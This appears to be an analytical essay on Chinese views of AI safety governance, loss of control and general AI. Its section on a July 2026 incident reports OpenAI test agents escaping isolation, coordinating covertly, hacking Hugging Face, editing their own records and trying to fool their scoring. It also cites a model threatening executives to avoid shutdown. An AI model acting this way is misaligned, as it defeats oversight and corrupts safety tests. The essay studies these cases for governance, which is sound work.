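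Weng's ideas about redundancy are more practical. He asks developers for at least three technically different safeguards at each point of risk, just as a mountaineer is safer with ropes of different materials because the same weakness will not break them all. Outsiders would test the safeguards and choose the best combination. A city that manages its services with AI should keep a simple offline version to keep water and power running. A medical chatbot would have to bring in a doctor after a set number of answers, though Weng does not say how many.

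The Chinese computer-science paper *基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类* (2026) divides AI safety questions into three groups according to what can be logically established. In the first, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. In the second, they can recognise a violation when it occurs but can never certify that none will occur. In the third, they cannot count on detecting even the violation. The paper concludes that current AI has not reached the third group, but recommends that governance move from advance proof to controls during operation, such as isolation, limited permissions, human approval and, as a last resort, a "kill switch". On this view, Weng's cut-off and varied safeguards are worth more than an audit that tries to certify a system permanently.

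### Harm to later generations

Weng's last standard is "interruption" (阻断), which means stopping today's harm from passing to people not yet born. It draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that technology must never endanger the conditions in which later generations live. Weng discusses three such harms: energy use, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of society.

Training AI uses electricity and causes carbon emissions that later generations will have to offset. Weng would grade systems on energy efficiency during training as well as on accuracy, publish rankings and tax the worst performers more heavily. He also proposes an "energy brake" in the hardware, but it would only send the user a message about excessive consumption.

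Ethical debt is the harm that developers leave for others to deal with. For example, face recognition and medical AI collect biological data that a future "super AI" might decrypt and abuse. Weng wants developers to screen systems for discrimination and breaches of privacy, and to repeat the screening as moral standards change. A company launching a new system would pay compensation for harm done by its previous one. Companies with a bad ethical record would face stricter reviews and could find it harder to get computing power.

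Weng takes the breakdown of society to mean that AI could dismantle the existing organisation of work within a century. Under the plan, factories would have to keep some steps that need skilled handwork, and firms that replaced workers with robots would pay to retrain those workers. Nurseries and restaurants would have to meet minimum proportions of human work, with a certificate similar to an organic food label. Developers would simulate a system's effects on the workers concerned before launching it.

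The comparison with Chernobyl fits this step poorly. The step covers high energy use and lost jobs, which can occur even when AI works exactly as its owners intend. Because radioactive contamination outlasts a reactor accident, one would expect the step to cover what an AI accident leaves behind, but Weng says little about lasting traces such as stolen information, copied programs or bad habits that a later model might learn.

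### Present accidents or machines beyond control

Most of Weng's examples concern existing technology, such as cars, diagnosis, trading programs, military drones and face recognition. He never uses the Chinese terms for strong AI or general AI, and he does not predict when superhuman machines will arrive or argue that anyone can build them. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear of runaway self-improvement in his survey of earlier work, but does not assess whether Bostrom is right.

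The worst case in Weng's plan is a full loss of control. In his conclusion he goes further, suggesting that vital sectors should have a group of people who live completely apart from AI. He takes the idea from the "Wallfacers" of the Chinese science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*, who make plans that an enemy cannot discover. Weng reasons that AI could not learn how the group's members think, which would make them humanity's last weapon against it. He concedes that this sounds like science fiction.

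Such people would be no use against a faulty diagnostic program. They make sense only if AI could become an opponent that understands people and resists them. Weng therefore treats superhuman AI as something to prepare for, without taking a position on whether it will come. He can do this because, under his rule for the worst case, he considers what would happen if prevention failed and sets the probability aside. The drawback is that he never explains how a misread road sign could lead to machines that people must hide from.

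### The July 2026 break-in

One way to try out the four steps is to apply them to an incident at the American company OpenAI. The incident happened a year after Weng published his paper, so this application is not his.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, on difficult computer security problems. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack was most intense between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents were responsible.

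The subject step would begin with the models. An internal research model, which had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, carried out most of the break-in. Its training had made matters worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had sometimes received rewards after solving problems by forbidden means, which is how errors become habits in Weng's account. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) as of security.

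The behaviour first appeared more than two months before the attack, so at least one of Weng's monthly audits could have found it in that time, provided that the audits covered models still in development. His displays and feedback buttons would not have helped, because an internal test has no ordinary users.

The company is also a subject, and at the process step it did not act on information it had. One of its teams had seen an agent using the unauthorised channel about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Axios reports that the staff on duty looked into the alarm and decided that the test could continue. Transparency had worked, but nobody was required to stop the test. Weng's plan would need a rule about which warnings halt a system and who may restart it.

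The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could deceive it. This is strong evidence for keeping records of what a system does and how it reasons, but an auditor can rely on those records only if the system cannot edit them.

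At the result step, the isolated environment failed and no other barrier stopped the agents in time. A physical cut-off would have been especially suitable here, because interrupting a test does little more than delay it, whereas shutting down a hospital's AI could endanger patients. But a cut-off needs a trigger, and OpenAI did not know for a week that it had an emergency.

A later episode supports an automatic cut-off more clearly, if the allegations about it are true. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that an agent escaped again during training on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested this account. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, American legislators had already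 introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a bill that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

The incident best supports Weng on the return to process, though not in the way he expected. Axios reports that on 19 July, within days of the first event, another OpenAI model in a separate test found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain new access to the company's systems. Weng was right that an accident is not over when the damage occurs, but his measures on energy, ethical compensation and employment would not have covered this material. A more useful measure would have been a clean-up standard requiring a company to find and remove what a misbehaving system leaves behind before running the next one.

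The incident was not an "AI Chernobyl". It meets Li Qiang's broad definition of loss of control, since the agents pursued goals nobody had intended and for some days nobody supervised them effectively. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Lianhe Zaobao explains, limits full loss of control to cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible, and OpenAI was able to isolate the models once it knew what they had done.

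### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would probably have advised Weng against the Chernobyl comparison. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of Nuclear Analogies", 2025), they argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology misunderstand both AI's dangers and how to govern it. They mainly criticise proposals to control AI internationally as governments control nuclear weapons, such as the UN Secretary-General's 2023 call for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

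Su and Jia think this comparison rests on a weak resemblance. Nuclear technology and AI each stand out from other technologies of their time, but this doesn't make them similar to each other. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large facilities, which inspectors can look for. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, spreads easily and benefits from open development. Nuclear technology has a few definite uses, while nobody can list all the uses of AI in advance.

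The politics also differ. Cold War arms control relied mainly on agreements between two rival powers with few economic ties. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and many other countries and organisations are involved in AI. Su and Jia worry that talk of a new nuclear age could push the two countries into an arms race, and that some American hawks use the Cold War comparison for this purpose.

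Most of this does not apply to Chernobyl. The accident happened at a civilian power station, and people can learn from it without believing in a contest between two superpowers. Weng mainly uses the name to mean an extreme failure of a technology that people thought they controlled. That comparison would hold even if nuclear weapons treaties had no lessons for AI.

One part of Su and Jia's critique does apply to Weng. They say that nuclear regulation suffers from unequal information, because the regulator knows what the danger is but not where it lies. With AI they see "common ignorance" (共同无知), because no one can accurately predict what the risks will be or where they will arise. Engineers can set limits on a reactor's temperature or pressure because they know how reactors fail. Weng borrows the idea of a safety threshold without comparable knowledge of AI, which may be why he cannot give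 it a number. His movable limit is a sensible response to this ignorance and resembles the adaptive regulation that Su and Jia favour. But constantly adjusting the limit helps only if officials know which signs of danger to measure.

Their argument also counts against the worldwide freeze, which would need the kind of central authority they consider unsuitable for such a widely dispersed technology.

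Su and Jia further object that nuclear comparisons spread panic, and suggest comparing AI to the internet, biotechnology, steam engines and electricity instead. He Zhe also chose electricity. Reducing panic is a reasonable aim in public communication, but it doesn't make an analogy accurate. Their claims that nobody can foresee the risks of AI and that people are exaggerating them are also hard to reconcile, because nobody can be confident that an unforeseeable risk is exaggerated. Part of their case was that AI had not yet met with a major crisis. The July 2026 break-in was not a disaster, but it has since weakened that reassurance.

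"Chernobyl" has the further disadvantage that people use it for different things. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted in 2026 that an AI Chernobyl would come that year or the next. According to *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he meant something like an attack on electricity generation or a week-long stoppage of the financial sector. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that the heads of AI companies fear a conspicuous tragedy that would turn the public against their whole industry.

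These meanings call for different precautions. A company that mostly feared for its reputation could concentrate on preventing visible accidents and neglect hidden ones, while Hinton's version calls for a focus on power stations and banks. Weng's worst case, in which social order collapses and people can no longer control machines, is far larger than either. Chernobyl is a poor model for that case because a reactor, like He Zhe's electricity grid, has no aims of its own.

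## Articles on advanced AI in Study Times and the school's journals

He Zhe's comment on DeepSeek and Weng's paper both appeared in journals from outside the school. Two recent articles on governing AI and algorithms can be traced to *Study Times* and the school's own journals, and outsiders wrote both. This sample is too small to show that the school's teachers avoid writing about strong AI or loss of control, and they may well have published other articles on these subjects.

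*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a survey of Chinese AI sceptics published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, names no one from the school and cites nothing in *Study Times*. Readers cannot conclude much from this either, because most of the sceptics in the survey object to waste, exaggerated promises and lost jobs, and only a few discuss machines that might surpass people or resist them.

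### A policy scholar and a propaganda official

Xue Lan and Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University published *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* ("Frontier Trends, Governance Challenges and Responses in AI Development") in *Administrative Reform* in 2024. Xue is influential because he heads a national expert committee on AI governance.

Xue and Wang think rapid progress in AI has made several governance problems worse: the costs and benefits of managing risk are out of balance, international institutions do not coordinate their work, and relations between countries are unstable. They recommend that China invest more in security, adopt "agile" governance (rules that officials revise quickly as the technology changes), encourage self-regulation and cooperate more with other countries.

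A developer that tests a model thoroughly pays for the tests and loses time, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the model might otherwise have harmed. Companies will therefore tend to test too little, which is a good reason for public spending. But it also makes self-regulation less promising, because companies have little reason to impose caution on themselves when they gain little from it.

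None of the four remedies depends on whether machines will ever equal people. Agile governance, however, requires time to learn from mistakes. It suits a faulty medical program, which officials can withdraw before they rewrite the rules, but better rules would come too late if people permanently lost control of a system.

The other article is by Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department. *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) reports that it appeared in *Study Times* shortly after a Politburo study session on online disorder. Zhao called on the authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms", so that technology would spread core socialist values and cultivate "noble aesthetic tastes".

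The words that Grey quotes are about what algorithms show the public, though they could sound like a proposal for AI alignment. An AI agent could express socialist values in every conversation and still break out of a test environment. Zhao's article is therefore evidence of how the Party wants to manage public opinion, but little evidence of whether people can control advanced AI.

### The case that AI will remain a tool

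A common argument against fearing strong AI is that machines lack consciousness and so can only ever be tools. Party publications and university journals outside the school have printed several versions of it. These articles do not show what the school's scholars think, but any scholar there who writes about strong AI will have to accept or answer the argument.

Yang Jianlei (2026) discusses AI in Marxist terms in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What Do We Need More as AI Grows Stronger?"), part of a feature in the Party theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿). Yang Jianlei begins by explaining that large models compress huge quantities of data, extract regularities and use these to predict new cases. Yang Jianlei regards this as a statistical simulation of intelligence. It recognises patterns far better than people do and has begun to contribute to scientific discovery, but it has no consciousness,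 makes no value judgements and bears no moral responsibility.

The rest of the argument comes from Marx's theory of history, which treats people's tools as a measure of how far their productive powers have developed. A steam engine embodies the labour and knowledge of the people who made it. Yang Jianlei thinks the same is true of AI, whose purpose is to free people from heavy, dull and dangerous work. On this view, anyone who panics about machines replacing humanity has misunderstood the technology, which could lead to mistakes in national strategy.

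If AI is a tool, the urgent questions are who owns it and how well it works. Yang Jianlei therefore worries about China's dependence on foreign chips and software. Others doubt that AI is a very good tool yet. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, who said in 2025 that large models still had a "significant gap" to close before they could really serve as tools of production.

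A 2016 essay, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), gives the argument a more philosophical basis. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players that year, could adjust and improve its own play, but the essay counts this as learning only in a metaphorical sense. Such a program might well pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person in conversation that it is human. Passing would have no bearing on whether it had intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, or qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the taste of salt.

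The essay concludes that machines will not escape human control under existing conditions. If people do "lose control" of one, it will be much like losing control of an aircraft, a high-speed train, a dam or a nuclear plant. The essay seems to allow an exception for future machines that use quantum mechanics.

Together, these texts suggest a stronger argument than any of them makes alone. To take control away from people, a machine would have to want something different from what they want. Only a being to whom things matter can want something, and nothing matters to a program that calculates likely outputs. A chatbot's statement that it wants to be free proves little, because it learned to write from people who have wishes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise thinks that people who expect machines to take over are largely projecting human behaviour onto them. So when AI does damage, the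 cause must be that people built it badly, gave it the wrong task or connected it to the wrong equipment.

The argument that AI is a tool also makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility. A company that says its AI "decided" to break into a server is close to excusing itself. Under this argument, the company has to answer for the break-in, just as the owner of a dam has to answer for a flood.

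### Whether a machine could be conscious

The tool argument assumes that machines will not become conscious. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, two philosophers at Xiamen University, argue that machines could have features of consciousness. They rely on functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in a larger system. On this theory, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and makes a creature cry out and protect the injured place.

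If functionalism is true, the same mental state could occur in very different materials, much as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Being made of silicon would not by itself prevent a computer from feeling pain.

Functionalism does not imply that any existing program is conscious. Wang and Ma argue that general AI of the kind ChatGPT represents is impossible in principle, although they think the known obstacles to AI's development can be overcome. Functionalism also has a well-known difficulty with qualia, since a machine might have a state with the entire functional role of pain and yet feel nothing. The 2016 essay relies on this possibility when it distinguishes passing the Turing test from having experiences.

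Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, leaves the question open. Tang's contribution to *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a collection in the Party magazine *Qunzhong* (群众), responds to Xi's question about how people should get along with machines that begin to think. Tang believes that AI already exceeds the strongest human brain in logical rigour and range of data, but still lacks morality, emotion, taste and intuition. Tang defines intuition as the ability to leap beyond logic to the heart of a matter.

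Tang does not assume that only people will ever have these qualities. If all human feelings are chemical reactions and nerve signals, AI should be able to feel whatever people feel. But Tang thinks this could be wrong, either because having a body makes human thought different from a machine's or because the human mind contains something people have never recognised through reason.

Tang and Yang Jianlei also disagree about what machines can do. Tang thinks AI is still far behind people in creativity. Yang Jianlei expects AI to turn innovation from a matter of chance into something people can calculate, even though he denies that it has any mind.

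The same applies to the claim that AI is "only statistics". In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering says that large models mainly calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. That may fairly describe how they work, but it sets no clear limit on what they can achieve. A system that produces probable text can produce a valid proof if its training has made valid proofs probable. Wu was answering questions about how to reduce the risks of AI agents, so he evidently did not think a lack of perception made them safe.

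### Losing control of something without a mind

In his glossary entry, Li Qiang explains that control requires an accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course. Both are abilities of the person in charge, and neither half of his definition of loss of control mentions consciousness. A virus has no mind, but people can lose control of an epidemic because they do not know where the infection is or cannot stop it spreading.

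A defender of the tool argument can accept this, because the 2016 essay already allows for failures like those of dams and nuclear plants, which engineers know a good deal about preventing. Weng uses a nuclear accident to alarm his readers, while the essay mentions nuclear power to reassure them. The disagreement is about whether advanced AI would fail the way a dam does.

There is good reason to think it would not, because a system that pursues a goal may do something very much like looking for a way around the engineers' repairs, which water pressing on a dam does not do. AlphaGo is a better example for the essay's opponents than for the essay. It had no qualia and no desire to win, but it still beat people, and whenever a player blocked one plan, it looked for another good move.

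The word "tool" hides this difference. In Marxist economics, a tool is something people use in production, and AI may well remain one. In everyday speech, the word also suggests something that does only what its user directs. A trading program is a tool in the economic sense, yet it could ruin its owner before anyone could stop it. Yang Jianlei writes that machines have already developed from passive tools into agents that perceive, decide and actively collaborate. This concedes much of the argument for worrying about loss of control, since a system that makes its own decisions can make ones that nobody intended.

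The continuity thesis involves a similar confusion, since it treats even superintelligence as a further development of the tool. Yang Qingfeng sees a philosophical break, separate from the technical one between tool and agent, when a superintelligent agent becomes something that can know. The technical break is enough to cause a control problem, even if the philosophical one never happens.

Zhong Yan (2026) draws a similar lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), which the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published on 24 July. Zhong says that AI has no malice and merely completes its task and removes whatever is in the way, and finds this worrying in itself. A capable system with enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a course of action its designers never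 imagined. The combined result of its actions may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe.

Zhong compares the OpenAI agents to an exam candidate who leaves the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Lianhe Zaobao's comparison, to a candidate who studies how to fool the marker, is closer to what the agents were doing. Fooling the marker is worse for control because people rely on test results to decide whether a system is safe to use.

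Zhong also cites Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which gradually uses up the Earth's materials, land and energy. The example exposes a weakness in Yang Jianlei's argument that AI's lack of value judgement is a reason not to fear it. A machine with no values beyond its task would have no reason to refuse an absurd order that a human factory manager would probably reject.

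A program that is good at finding ways to finish its task may also find ways to keep running, because it cannot finish after someone has switched it off. It would not need to fear death to do this. Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models. According to Fu, he cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid a shutdown, apparently in a staged test. The example does not establish why the model did this. It may have been protecting its task or imitating the many stories in which machines behave this way.

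Tang suggests why imitation could be dangerous too. He calls AI a mirror of human intelligence, and argues that the deceit, plunder, hatred and war in human relations are bound to affect how it thinks. A system doesn't need to be conscious for this to happen, since it can reproduce deceptive behaviour from its training data just as it reproduces grammar. Tang's remedy is for people to learn to live humanely with one another first, and he expects relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous until they do. This is far too slow as a safety measure, because developers will not wait for people to change.

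Consciousness might make AI more dangerous by giving it interests of its own to protect. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and colleagues list uncontrollable autonomous consciousness as a source of danger from strong AI. They also list models that people cannot interpret, and unreliable algorithms and hardware. These other dangers would remain even if machines could never be conscious.

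A better reason for calm is that AI systems may not yet be capable enough to escape control for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Lianhe Zaobao explains, ties the risk to a system's abilities, its tendency to act against people's wishes and the access people give it. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing AI lacked the full set of abilities needed for a complete loss of control. Evaluators can test this conclusion, unlike a claim about consciousness, and will have to keep testing it as systems improve.

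### Blaming the owners

Yuan Wei argues from a Marxist position in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?") that AI is fundamentally different from people and that its benefits and risks both come from how people use it. That use depends on the mode of production, meaning the way a society organises work and ownership, so Yuan treats whether AI serves or endangers society as ultimately a question about society rather than about machines.

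The 2016 essay ends with a related worry that a few people could use technology to damage others' freedom and dignity more easily and less visibly. Cugurullo shares it and objects to the habit of describing AI as human-like and autonomous.

Zhong accepts that AI could escape control but likewise blames the system around it. Zhong says the United States leaves AI development to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as proof. Zhong thinks the European Union makes the opposite mistake, regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation.

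This argument has some merit. A company racing its competitors has a reason to shorten tests and ignore warnings, so the way a society organises its industry can affect how careful developers are. But one incident at an American company cannot show that a Chinese laboratory would have avoided it, and the temptation to rush also exists outside private markets. Fu describes Chinese provinces competing to build AI industries whether or not they are suited to it. The Party secretary of Guangxi said that the region "cannot be absent" from AI, and in July 2025 Xi asked whether every province should develop in this direction.

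Changing who owns AI does not solve the technical problem. If a state laboratory had misplaced rewards in training as OpenAI did, its model would have learned the same bad habits. A society that chose better goals for its machines would still need engineers who knew how to make the machines pursue them.

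## Whether and when: the writers' judgements compared and tested

The urgency of controlling superhuman AI depends on whether anyone can build it and how soon. The two authors at the school say little about whether it can be built and nothing about when.

| Author | Year | Meaning of "general AI" | Can AI equal or surpass people? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Zhe, professor | 2025 | Unclear; his reasons best suit versatile models like today's | Mentions in passing devices "smarter than humans" | Silent |
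| Weng, doctoral student | 2025 | Does not use the term | Silent, though he plans for machines beyond control | Silent |

The gaps probably reflect what the two men study more than what they believe. China's National Social Science Fund supported both men's research, He Zhe's under a grant to study how new information technology changes government and Weng's under a grant to study national security law. Neither subject requires a forecast of machine intelligence, and Weng's rule of planning for the worst case makes one unnecessary. The lack of a date doesn't make either man a sceptic. Chinese scientists outside the school have said much more, and they disagree.

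### Gao Wen in 2021 and 2026

Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote an early Chinese paper on the dangers of strong AI. Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and colleagues published it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security and independence from foreign suppliers. The Chinese title refers to strong AI and the English one to artificial general intelligence, so the seven authors evidently treated the terms as equivalent. They meant systems that could handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each kind. They also associated such systems with consciousness and values.

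The paper traces the danger to three sources. One is that people cannot interpret the models. If a medical system makes a diagnosis and nobody knows which factors it considered, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics and cannot rule out that an irrelevant factor influenced the result.

Another source is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The authors recall a European rocket that failed because its software produced a number too long for the hardware to store, and a Wall Street crash that they attribute to a false assumption in a pricing program. Neither program was intelligent, but a very capable system could also fail because of a simple error.

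The last source is "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. People would design the first version of a strong AI, but it might then work out its own rules for developing further, and do this more efficiently than they could. Each improvement would make the next easier, until the system was far beyond human understanding. This account combines consciousness with the ability to improve one's own design, but a machine could have either without the other.

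The authors also doubted that testing would give enough warning. An AI that can analyse its situation may change its strategy, so good behaviour in early tests does not show how it will behave later. They concluded that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe by default, and that AI should serve people passively rather than learn on its own initiative. They gave no date for strong AI, but thought scientists might understand brains well enough within 20 years to design a new kind of computer that could run it.

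Gao seemed much less worried in early December 2026, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, had just published essays expressing unease about the speed of AI development. Gao replied that "development is paramount" and that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy rather than hold it back over any single worry, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

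However, Gao would allow restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are roughly the systems that the 2021 paper warned about, so he has not clearly abandoned his earlier warning. He now presents the danger as limited to one class of systems, which regulators can restrict while everything else goes ahead.

This works only if someone can tell which systems belong to that class. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that even a model's developer might not foresee that it was about to exceed its limits. Gao's paper had given a reason to expect this, since a capable system may behave well in early tests and change later. A regulator who waited for proof that a model could rewrite its goals might get that proof only when the model did so.

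Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposed a slowdown for a different reason. He told the forum that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead could benefit from a general slowdown. But Altman said that slowing his own company put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a person's interest in a conclusion does not make it false. Gong also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force. But reactors and dams are also engineering systems built by people, and some have failed.

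Huang Tiejun, another of the seven authors, has become more relaxed about interpreting AI. World Journal reported that at a Beijing conference in June 2026 he acknowledged people's worries about AI agents they cannot explain, but pointed out that the human brain is also a complicated "black box". He believes people and AI will find a way to live together. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can predict one another fairly well thanks to their similar brains and thousands of years of experience with human motives, and they have neither advantage with a new machine.

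### Yi Zeng's case for going slower

Yi Zeng, the AI ethicist who warned that superintelligence might see people as ants, agrees that strong AI could be dangerous but wants developers to slow down. In China Daily's February interview *Superintelligence development* (2026), he distinguishes general AI from superintelligence. He defines general AI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches the human level, and he thinks it has broad uses. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow.

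Yi Zeng's argument for caution does not depend on predicting when superintelligence will come. If its goals differ even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn that small difference into a catastrophe. Developers currently shape a model's behaviour mainly by having people judge its answers and training it to give the answers they prefer. He expects this method to fail with superintelligence. A likely reason is that people cannot reliably judge answers they do not understand. He concludes that it is better to go somewhat slower than to risk an irreversible situation.

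Yi Zeng's concern dates back to at least 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He told the journalist Shen Qiusha (2023) that large models could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. He thought six months would be too short to prepare but would achieve more than doing nothing.

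Gao and Yi Zeng are partly talking about different things. Gao was defending AI development in general, while Yi Zeng was worried about superintelligence, which Gao might well put in the class he would restrict. But they do disagree about the burden of proof. Gao wants a good reason before anyone restrains developers, whereas Yi Zeng wants a foundation of safety before developers go on. Yi Zeng's rule is better if one mistake could be final, but if mistakes can be corrected, Gao's is better, because most new systems will be useful and regulators can withdraw the bad ones.

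The two scientists differ more sharply over what a safe system would be like. Yi Zeng's ideal is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, because he doubts that rules imposed from outside would be enough. The 2021 paper recommended strict limits on a strong AI's basic values. A machine that worked out its own morality would be changing its own goals, or doing something very close to it, and the ability to do that is one of Gao's two grounds for restriction. Yi Zeng hopes such a machine would become "superaltruistic", but he acknowledges it might become malevolent and does not explain how its makers could ensure the better result.

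### Whether large models lead to general AI

Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and honorary head of the China Computer Federation, has argued that the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, can hardly produce true general AI on its own, according to 21st Century Business Herald (2026). In a later article in the federation's magazine, *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, Li Guojie (2026) argues that general AI should not be the main aim, at least if the plan is to reach it through large language models. He thinks China needs "trustworthy and usable AI" and more "bounded intelligence".

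Li Guojie's advice about the aim does not depend on his judgement of the Transformer. Even if large models were certain to reach the human level, a hospital would gain nothing from a diagnostic system's ability to trade shares or write malicious software, and each extra ability would give the system another way to do harm. However, broad training helps a model with narrow work, because a patient's description of an illness may involve diet, housing or a foreign language. Li Guojie's proposal allows for this, since he would develop general AI in data centres alongside specialised systems.

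A November 2026 essay in Guangming Daily also argues against treating ability as the main question. According to the essay, those who celebrate new test scores and those who call for a pause both think of generality as a ceiling, and argue over how high and how fast to raise it. The author would ask whether people can observe what a system does, trace the causes of its errors and restrain it. This is a good test for deciding whether to release a system, but it does not replace the question of how capable systems will become, because a method of restraint that works on one model may fail on a stronger one.

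DeepSeek changed the argument about how to reach general AI. Li Guojie's *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025) credits the company with ending the "superstition" that developing AI requires enormous computing power and spending. Investors apparently drew a similar conclusion, since the chip company Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars in market value in a day. But DeepSeek's success is much better evidence about the cost of AI than about how far AI is from human level, although cheaper development lets more laboratories try to close the gap.

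Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants China to explore several routes at once. In an interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he criticised the American focus on large models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. The alternatives include modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data, which is closer to how children learn. Since Zhu runs an institute devoted to general AI, his criticism of large models should not be read as a claim that machines will never equal people.

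In a talk published by Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, the speaker gives a rare numerical forecast, predicting that large models will lead to general AI within 15 to 20 years. The speaker also predicts that new technology may displace the Transformer within five years, because existing methods use far more energy than the brain and need to become about a hundred times more efficient. The speaker and Li Guojie could therefore agree that general AI needs more than the Transformer, despite their apparent disagreement, though the speaker expects someone to invent what is missing.

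Businesspeople can be more confident. Wu Yongming, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, has called general AI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He said this while announcing his company's strategy, and he would have found it hard to raise money for a goal he called doubtful. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains in Fu's survey that people promise too much on the basis of isolated successes with AI and ignore the conditions that made them possible.

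### The same model under different definitions

Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in 2024 that technical writing about general AI has no consistent definition of it or standard for measuring it. He calls this a "nominalist dilemma", in which people use the same term but may not be referring to the same thing. DeepSeek's R1 model shows how much difference the lack of a consistent definition or standard makes.

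Su and Jia, the critics of nuclear analogies, write that large language models represent "general AI technology". R1 is a large language model, so it is general AI under this definition. It can write a letter, translate it and work through a mathematical problem, none of which a face-recognition program can do. Wu Wenjun and colleagues (2025) likewise describe DeepSeek as an important Chinese effort in the field. They explain that R1's makers improved its logical reasoning by combining reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, with training on prepared examples.

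*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, describing general AI as a hypothetical state in which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks. R1 does not meet this definition. It produces text, so it can explain how to repair a pipe or fold a shirt but cannot do either, and much human work is physical. Connecting R1 to a robot, as He Zhe imagines, would meet the definition only if the combination could do such work about as well as a person.

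Both answers describe the same model, R1. A person who says that general AI has arrived and one who says it is still far off may agree about everything the model can and cannot do. Replacing the term with each person's definition helps show whether they really disagree. For example, "large language models have arrived" and "no machine yet matches people at most tasks" can both be true.

Yi Zeng's definition lies somewhere between the two, because a tool that "approaches" the human level would count, and he does not say how close it must come. Two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether R1 qualifies.

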